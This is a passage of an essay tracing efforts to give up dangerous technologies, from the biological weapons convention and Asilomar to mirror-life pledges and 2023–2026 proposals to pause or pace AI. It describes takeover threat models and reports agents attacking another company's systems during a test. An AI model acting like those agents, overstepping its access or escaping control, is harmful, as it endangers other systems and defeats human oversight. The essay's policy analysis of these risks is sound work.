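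Governments began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. In July 2001, fifteen months after Joy's essay appeared, the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed by the end of the year. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats, since a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and that they would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defences. Joy had foreseen the trouble over trade secrets. But he had also written that work on the convention and other treaties gave people a good start on verification, and for biology that proved much too hopeful.

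Opponents of bans used the Soviet violation to support their case. Jacobstein (2006) pointed out in the Foresight Institute's draft *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the biological treaty "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". He argued that even if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent could still develop and use the technology.

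This argument is strongest when a single violation would be catastrophic. The largest violation in the convention's history was not, partly because of luck, and the people it is known to have killed died in an accident. The argument also leaves open how many more countries would have built biological weapons without a treaty. The convention's members have not made cheating difficult, but they have made these weapons shameful. No government today openly claims to have or want them, whereas several boast of their nuclear weapons.

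The biological weapons case is some evidence against the competition argument. American officials suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, and by the early 1990s they had very good evidence of it, but the United States did not go back to making the weapons. It could accept falling behind because it had other ways to deter an attack. This shows that a country can stop alone when it can do without the thing it gives up. But it is little evidence of whether anyone would give up the technologies Joy wanted to limit, which companies expected to be extremely profitable.

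### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards.

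Berg and several of the other signers were leaders in the field, so they were asking themselves to stop as well. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after another biologist objected to it. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone got hurt, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously. On the last day most of them agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Harmless experiments could be done on an ordinary bench, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too feeble to survive outside,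 and a few had to wait.

The pause had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines that bound everyone who took its money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Jacobstein says privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review.

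Compliance was easy for several reasons. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their directors knew one another. Most of these laboratories depended on public money that an agency could withdraw. There were no products to sell yet (Genentech, an early biotechnology company, opened in 1976), so nobody lost customers to a rival by waiting. The letter also asked only for a delay, and a biologist who waited until 1975 could still do nearly all of the postponed work and publish it.

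Outsiders had little part in the decision. The organisers at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and kept weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting to apply the same techniques to weapons. The pause worked among scientists who published their results and needed one another's good opinion, but there is no reason to think it had any effect on people who worked in secret.

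Nobody can say that the pause prevented a disaster, either. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. But in 1974 nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and finding out required biologists to accept a few months' delay and some tiresome paperwork. That looks worthwhile, even though the danger turned out to be small and critics could call the pause a false alarm.

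### Guidelines for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute hoped to repeat this success. Its guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, a year before Joy's essay. The drafters, who included Drexler and Merkle, were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when the essay came out. They invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000, and Jacobstein records that Joy made several constructive suggestions. One was to require developers to carry insurance. This would give insurers a financial reason to look for possible accidents in advance. The institute then put the guidelines on its website.

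The guidelines' main rule was the fine-grained one Kurzweil liked, against machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Later versions turned the rules into scorecards, on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce by law, perhaps with unannounced inspections and stiff penalties. He also admitted that talking openly about long-term risks and regulation had made people reluctant to accept the guidelines.

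Nobody has broken the main rule against building a free-living replicator, but nobody has been able to build one. A laboratory that made this promise gave up nothing in 2000 and would give up nothing today. Drexler later argued that factories could do the work without replicators, which makes companies more likely to keep the promise if replicators become possible. His argument doesn't help against a military programme or a terrorist. A scorecard that people fill in for themselves provides hardly any verification.

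Campaigners wanted much broader restrictions. In 2002 and 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called on governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had rules to protect people and the environment. The group also worried about self-replicating machines, but its most immediate concern was that people might breathe in tiny particles. No government agreed to the halt.

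The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report included an annex on self-replicating machines, in which they said they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. They did not support a general moratorium, but they wanted a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. This moratorium on a particular use was much easier to define than a halt to nanotechnology.

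### What Congress asked and what it was told

The United States Congress came closest to taking up Joy's worries officially. InternetNews' *Bush Signs Nanotechnology Bill* reported that in December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), directed officials to ensure American leadership in the field and speed up its commercial use. The same list required them to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

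Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies to keep its development responsible. The study was to cover six subjects:

- self-replicating machines at the nanoscale;
- the release of such machines into natural environments;
- encryption;
- defensive technologies;
- the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence;
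- its use in developing artificial intelligence.

Apart from encryption, this could almost be a summary of the argument between Joy and his critics. The National Research Council responded in *A Matter of Size* (2006), whose chapter on responsible development deals mostly with the effects of nanomaterials on health, safety and the environment. The chapter describes experiments in which carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, proved toxic to the lungs of mice and rats, and it recommends more research of this kind. It gives a few pages to ethical and social concerns, which the committee says were not central to its work. It does not discuss self-replicating machines or artificial intelligence.

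The people running the study almost certainly knew about the subject. Jacobstein had presented the Foresight guidelines to a National Academy workshop on molecular manufacturing in February 2005. But at the National Research Council's workshop on responsible development that March, officials and scientists talked mainly about toxicology, workplace safety and what to call the new materials.

It was reasonable for the committee to study nanotubes first, since workers were already handling them, while nobody had built a replicator and perhaps nobody ever would. But Congress had asked whether rules were needed. The committee could have answered in a paragraph that they were not needed yet, and said what discovery would change its mind. Joy had thought people would lack this kind of early warning.

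### A genome already in print

When Kurzweil and Joy objected in October 2005 to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, the genome was already in a public database, where anyone could copy it.

A new federal advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research and supported publication, reasoning that understanding why the virus killed so many people would help scientists prepare for the next pandemic. Kurzweil and Joy thought the same information would help an attacker more. Neither side could measure the two effects, and the genome stayed public.

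In January 2012, after an outcry over experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for sixty days, and the pause lasted a year. The advisory board had asked two journals to leave out some details, but it later dropped its objections to revised versions of the papers. The journals published them, so the attempt to withhold knowledge failed, as it had in 2005.

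American policy has since moved partly towards Kurzweil and Joy's position. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) announced that it would no longer fund research that makes germs more dangerous in any of seven ways, including recreating an extinct germ. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, gives the 1918 virus as an example. The rule concerns making the virus, but the genome is still available.

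### Bacteria that nobody has made

The July 2026 policy also covers mirror organisms, which scientists have asked one another not to create. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

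In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards mirror life, warned in *Science* against creating it. They thought it might become possible within ten to thirty years. Some of them explained in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise germs partly by shape and might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also leave it alone. It could then spread like an invasive species, infecting people, animals and plants.

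The halt to mirror-life research is probably the closest anyone has come to what Joy asked for. The scientists acted before the dangerous organisms existed, and some gave up their own work. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. By mid-2025, the scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life, and in July 2026 BBC Science Focus reported no known projects.

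The scientists also met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the conference there on recombinant DNA. After the meeting, nearly a hundred researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms.

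Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice fairly little, because they would have few uses. Individual mirror molecules are more promising, since some may make longer-lasting medicines, and they cannot reproduce. Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that studies such molecules, told BBC Science Focus that the debate is easier than most for this reason. Scientists still disagree about how far towards a mirror cell research should go. Some would allow work on its more complex parts, which could be useful in research and manufacturing. Oehm wants to stop well short of the danger, because if the limit were set just before disaster, a small violation would be enough to cause it.

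David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions the warning. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for mirror bacteria escaping the immune system is not strong. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked a strong immune response, and he expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. He thinks drug-resistant germs are a bigger threat. If he is right, people will have lost little by leaving mirror bacteria alone. His objection would be stronger against a ban that also stopped the useful work on mirror molecules.

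The statement's supporters acknowledge that its signatories are not the people most likely to cause trouble, and want governments to turn scientists' restraint into policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders. Others have proposed adding mirror life to the Biological Weapons Convention, which would give the ban a legal basis but no inspectors. A more practical idea is to limit the kinds of mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. Despite Joy's fears, inspectors will have something to watch for as long as anyone trying to make mirror life has to buy parts from a commercial supplier.

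### The American funding ban

The United States Government has so far gone further than these proposals in one respect, by refusing federal money for creating mirror organisms. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposed work falls under the policy, and a review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. A scientist who fails to report forbidden research can lose federal funding for up to five years. Control over federal funding also made the recombinant DNA guidelines effective, and it has the same limit here, since the government admits that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless the work involves foreign countries or institutions on a list of concern.

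Some scientists think the policy is too broad, mostly because of its effect on ordinary disease research. The American Society for Microbiology said it would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, Huxiu reports. Mirror life is one of the policy's clearer parts, because it is much easier to tell whether somebody is trying to build a mirror bacterium than whether an experiment on tuberculosis might make the disease slightly worse.

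In September 2026 Huxiu noted that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and that some scientists thought a ban premature. In November Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. A detector could warn of an escape and might one day help inspectors, but it would not reveal a laboratory that was still trying to create mirror life.

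| What people were to give up | Who gave it up | How anyone checked | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| National control of atomic weapons work (Baruch Plan, 1946) | Nobody | An international authority would have owned the mines and sent inspectors | It never began |
| Biological weapons (1969) | The United States, alone | No outside inspection | Largely; the CIA kept some toxin |
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Now more than 180 countries | No inspectors; members can complain to the Security Council | The Soviet Union and South Africa cheated; most members seem to have complied |
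| Certain recombinant DNA experiments (1974–1975) | Biologists worldwide | Colleagues knew one another's work; the NIH later controlled grants | Yes, for about seven months, until rules replaced it |
| Free-living nanotechnology replicators (from 2000) | Anyone who followed the Foresight guidelines | People scored themselves | Untested, because nobody can build one |
| Publication of the 1918 flu genome (2005) | Nobody | No system | The genome was already public |
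| Mirror bacteria (from 2024) | Scientists and some funders; the US government stopped funding in 2026 | Public pledges; in the United States, written statements and audits | No known projects by July 2026, but nobody can make one yet |

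## From relinquishment to an AI pause (2002–2026)

For about twenty years after Joy's essay, hardly anyone who worried about intelligent machines asked others not to build them. Most thought that somebody would build the machines regardless, and that the useful work was making them safe. Biologists, by contrast, asked one another not to create mirror bacteria when nobody could yet do so.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) discussed disasters that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. He listed Joy's essay among his references and thanked Joy for discussions. He was no less worried than Joy, since he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 per cent.

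### Choosing the order

Bostrom thought people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology that could make a lot of money. With many independent governments and limited surveillance, some developers will evade any ban, especially if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban can be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the escape of a single self-replicating machine could be fatal.

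People can still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before engineered germs.

The idea is harder to apply to a technology that both threatens and protects, as Bostrom thought superintelligence would. He wanted superintelligence developed early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

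This argument is strongest if superintelligence will be about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can learn to control it by working on the problem longer, a later superintelligence would be safer. Nanotechnology replicators, the danger Bostrom most wanted superintelligence to help with, have also not appeared, so the case for hurrying looks weaker now than it did in 2002.

Bostrom's definition also counts against broad relinquishment. A world government that permanently ended technological progress would cripple humanity's potential forever, which is itself an existential disaster under the definition. A temporary moratorium would not meet the definition.

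He was prepared to see governments impose limits by force. If a laboratory built a general assembler before anyone had defences, he thought responsible countries should restrict its use, monitor compliance, press the others to join and, as a last resort, attack a country that refused. He thought such restriction might be necessary in an emergency, for a limited time.

### Twenty years of doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who had co-founded a small institute to work on AI safety, was more sceptical of agreements. He wrote a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. The August 2006 draft opens with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky 2006). The chapter, published in 2008, sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, and a single defector can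 ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most voters or most countries, and can work if there are decades to build a movement. A third kind needs only one group with enough talent and money to do a particular job.

Yudkowsky called strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, though he noted that people still propose them. He put his hopes in a small group that would learn how to build a safe AI. But a ban doesn't always need everyone's consent. If a few countries make all the essential equipment, they can restrict the rest of the world, which makes the ban closer to his second kind of strategy. In 2008 the essential equipment was an ordinary computer, so he had little reason to consider this.

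*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed proposals for what society could do, for constraining a machine from outside, and for building machines that would be safe by design. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The survey used Joy's word, relinquishment, for a group of social proposals that included outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware.

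Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They judged that it had the same problems as ordinary regulation, but worse. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had successfully given up for good, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. Their account of the history was fair, since the restrictions that had held were mostly on weapons and particular experiments. But a moratorium doesn't have to meet the demanding standard of lasting for good. Yampolskiy later argued that nobody should build superintelligence.

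In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the war over machines in Butler's *Erewhon*. He thought a ban on general-purpose AI would be hard to enforce, because progress came largely from mathematical ideas and nobody could know in advance which ones to forbid. Joy had faced the same difficulty with dangerous knowledge. Less than four years after the book came out, Russell signed a letter asking for a pause.

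### Grace reopens the question

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published the essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She found it odd that people who feared a machine might destroy humanity would consider building a safer one first, but would hardly discuss trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. Her group had surveyed machine-learning researchers that year, and their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

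Grace thought her colleagues had dismissed a slowdown because they pictured an extreme version, such as a perfect worldwide ban. Less extreme options included researchers declining to do certain work, companies publishing less, and governments adding ordinary safety rules. A delay of a few years could be useful even if AI development then resumed.

She also listed valuable technologies that people had held back for long periods, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people a year. She recognised that some of these restrictions did more harm than good, but they still count against the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology.

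She answered the competition argument by suggesting that AI might not be a normal arms race, in which the winner gains at the loser's expense. If the prize is a machine that nobody can control, the winner dies too, and a government that understood this would not want to win. Between these extremes, the right choice depends on how bad a rival's victory would be and how much racing adds to the danger. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent, for example, a government would have to think a rival's victory very bad to prefer racing.

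The weakness in Grace's argument is that both sides have to believe the warning. A government that expects to control the machine still has a reason to race, and may suspect that anyone who says otherwise wants it to fall behind. The argument therefore relies on persuasion, which Grace could not show to be effective enough. She also insisted that choosing among technologies was not Luddism.

### Six months

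Three months later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that works on dangers from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It had two demands:

- All AI laboratories should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include all the key actors.
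- If they could not arrange this quickly, governments should step in with a moratorium.

The laboratories were to spend the time working with outside experts on shared safety rules. The signatories said they wanted to pause only the race to build ever larger and less predictable models, not AI in general. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

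"Pause Giant AI Experiments" raises the succession argument when it asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter names neither Butler nor Joy, but its notes cite books by Russell and Bostrom. Its precedents are the restraint shown over human cloning, changes to inheritable genes and some research on dangerous germs.

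No laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company in July. When the six months ended in September, Google was working on a larger model.

The terms would have been hard to enforce even if the companies had been willing. "More powerful than GPT-4" did not set a measurable limit, and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had used for GPT-4. Nobody was assigned to check compliance. Six months was also a short time to produce safety rules that scientists did not yet know how to write.

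Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later made this last criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against using up all the available time in 2023, but a weaker one against preparing. Governments could have used those months to work out how to count chips or inspect a data centre, and neither task required a capable model.

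Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought six months was too little. In an article for *Time* that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip sold, be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods became more efficient. He had apparently stopped relying on a small group to build a safe AI first, and now, like Bostrom in 2002, proposed using force against anyone who refused to cooperate.

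### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did Steve Wozniak of Apple, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 others also signed.

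The prohibition in the statement is in effect a moratorium, since it would end when the two conditions were met. The statement improves on the 2023 letter by dropping the fixed term, which would have run out whether or not anyone had solved the problem. But it does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or at what point a company's work would count as developing superintelligence. A company can reach superintelligence by improving ordinary products for years, without starting a separate project to build it.

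Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had argued for a stricter rule a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot read its aims from the result.
2. Good performance in training does not show that a system wants what its makers want. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it meant energy, and people responded by inventing sweeteners without any.
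3. A superintelligence with even slightly different aims would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and would be able to take them.
4. Nobody would get a second attempt.

The first two steps, which extend Wiener's point about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, are the best supported. The third is less certain, because a machine might have aims that leave room for people, or several machines might keep one another in check. The title claims far more confidence than the policy needs, since most people would still want to stop if the chance of everyone dying were one in ten.

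Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want governments to outlaw publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods. Unlike Joy, they specify which knowledge people should stop pursuing, and it covers a large part of modern computer science.

### What the draft treaties would count

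In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence but lets people keep using existing AI.

The draft's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would start at roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI had used three years earlier.

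Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to move them to registered sites where inspectors could monitor them. Smaller owners could hardly break the training limit of 10²⁴ operations by themselves. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might average 4 × 10¹⁴ during training, so sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about seven hours.

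Inspectors would therefore have to find big data centres and check what the permitted ones were doing. Finding them is fairly easy because they need a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised equipment. Checking their use is harder because a data centre that answers customers' questions contains the same chips as one that trains a forbidden model, and seven hours of training would be a small part of a year's operation. Under the draft, chip makers would report what they produced, inspectors would check how owners used the chips, governments would watch for hidden sites with satellites and other intelligence, and members would protect whistle-blowers. Some of the technical methods for checking a chip's work still need development.

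ControlAI, a campaign group, had published a different plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. It proposed preventing superintelligence for twenty years while countries built institutions to manage it. Governments would license large amounts of computing power and ban particular abilities, such as breaking out of a controlled environment or improving other AI systems. A ban on abilities addresses the danger more directly than a limit on computing operations, but it is harder to apply in advance because people may discover what a system can do only after they have trained it.

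No government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues said plainly that the political will did not exist.

### The companies ask to go slower

The argument changed in the summer of 2026, when AI systems began to speed up the building of their successors, the process Good had called an intelligence explosion. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents also attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the Internet.

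Amodei asked for "pacing", which he distinguished from halting. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
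3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify it.

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Their support is unusual in this history. Sun did not propose limits when Joy did, and no steam-engine maker is known to have sided with Butler. Caution about their support is also reasonable, because a slowdown that binds everyone would protect the companies already ahead. The outside evaluators therefore matter, because they give others some way to tell whether a company has actually delayed its work or only said it would.

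Others wanted more. On 23 September, American lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). His 2024 plan had asked for a twenty-year ban. When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination that week, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), *Statement*). By late November, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a warning from Meta's chief that superintelligence was arriving.

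In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation. They include what *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training effort (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company can therefore hold back some work without waiting for a treaty, though one delay is little evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

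### Bills that would limit the speed

Three members of the House of Representatives, including Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, they promised safety requirements, fines and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. States would be free to pass stricter laws.

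A fuller discussion draft followed. Most importantly for this history, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally.

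Two rival bills are weaker in this respect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but a company might never release a system that it uses only to design the next one. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and it would leave the setting of limits to officials, who would have to decide how to measure capabilities and how fast to let them grow. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only after eighteen months, which Hashim and colleagues called a very long wait at the present rate of progress. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the summer of 2028.

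California legislators went into more detail in December. From 1 April 2027, a state bill called SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that a very large AI developer may use for research and development. It would also impose a waiting period after a developer finishes a model, during which the developer could test it and sell access to it but could not use it to help build better AI. The waiting period is a direct attempt to slow an intelligence explosion, because it would delay each new model's contribution to the next. The bill does not yet give the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait.

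Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who had advised one of the bill's sponsors, supported it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but found serious faults. The bill exempts models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a company could use a smaller, better-designed model for its research. Developers could choose how to measure their own computing, and nobody independent would check their figures until October 2028. Lifland and colleagues feared the bill would come too late even if legislators corrected the exemption. Their forecasts for when an AI would outperform the best human AI researchers all fell in 2027, the earliest in May. They thought the bill might gain a year or so if things went very well.

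### Chips and knowledge

Joy feared technologies that need only knowledge, but today's leading AI systems also need scarce chips and large data centres. A few companies design the chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes computing power unusually easy to govern. Officials can find it, count it and keep it from particular users, which they cannot do with knowledge.

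Inspectors like those who visit nuclear plants could do much of the work. The feasibility judgements made from 2002 to 2019 were reasonable at the time, but they depended partly on a fact about equipment that is no longer true.

Counting chips is possible, but it has not necessarily been done well. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, about Nvidia chips that had gone to China through a company called Megaspeed despite American export limits. Huang denied knowing about this. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia had sent to Megaspeed. An agreement to pause would need much better records, including of chips already sold.

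Better algorithms are a deeper problem. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes nearly 2 × 10²⁶ today, and a fixed limit would gradually lose its effect. Governments could lower the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed, but each reduction would bring more machines under inspection. Eventually these might include ordinary office computers, and inspectors would again face Joy's problem of searching a great many rooms.

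The alternative is to slow the research as well, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the draft from Scher and colleagues would both restrict it. Limits on research would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a new method can fit in an email. But AI researchers mostly test their ideas by running large experiments, so a limit on chips would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms too. How much it would do so is one of the main unknowns, and it largely determines how long a pause could last.

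Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a further difficulty. The best are only some months behind the leading models. No inspector can recall the copies, and people can run and modify them with far fewer chips than training them required. A pause would do nothing about the dangers these models already pose, but it could prevent more capable open-weight models if the developers who publish them also stopped. Most of the best current ones come from Chinese developers, whom an American pause would not bind.

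### The case for going on

The best argument against a pause combines rivalry between states with the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how well societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. On this view, careful developers should stay in front, because if they stop, less careful ones will shape the future. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, a promise similar to one Joy had made about his own software.

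Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that a slowdown within one country cannot last long enough. He thinks making superintelligence very safe would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

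They disagree largely about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a country with a short lead can spend some of it on safety and still be first. If Lifland is right, the country would use up its lead and still not know how to control the machine, so only an agreement would help.

A unilateral pause would probably not persuade a rival that it was real. Soviet scientists did not believe Nixon when he gave up biological weapons. American data centres would keep serving customers during a pause on research, so they would look as busy as before from a satellite. China would need people inside the companies, or reliable checks on the chips, to know that the research had stopped. The outside evaluators Amodei wants could be a start, but the Chinese government would have no obvious reason to trust evaluators invited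 by American companies.

The competition argument may also be weaker than it looks. The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls, including the loss of its power. It would not have to trust the United States to agree to limits that both could verify. Nobody knows whether it would agree, since the two governments have not seriously tried to negotiate a halt.

Advocates of a pause have more difficulty answering the argument from AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. Bostrom had acknowledged this argument in 2002, writing that if one cares mainly about people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would come too late for nearly all of them. In a 2026 paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", he compared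 developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die.

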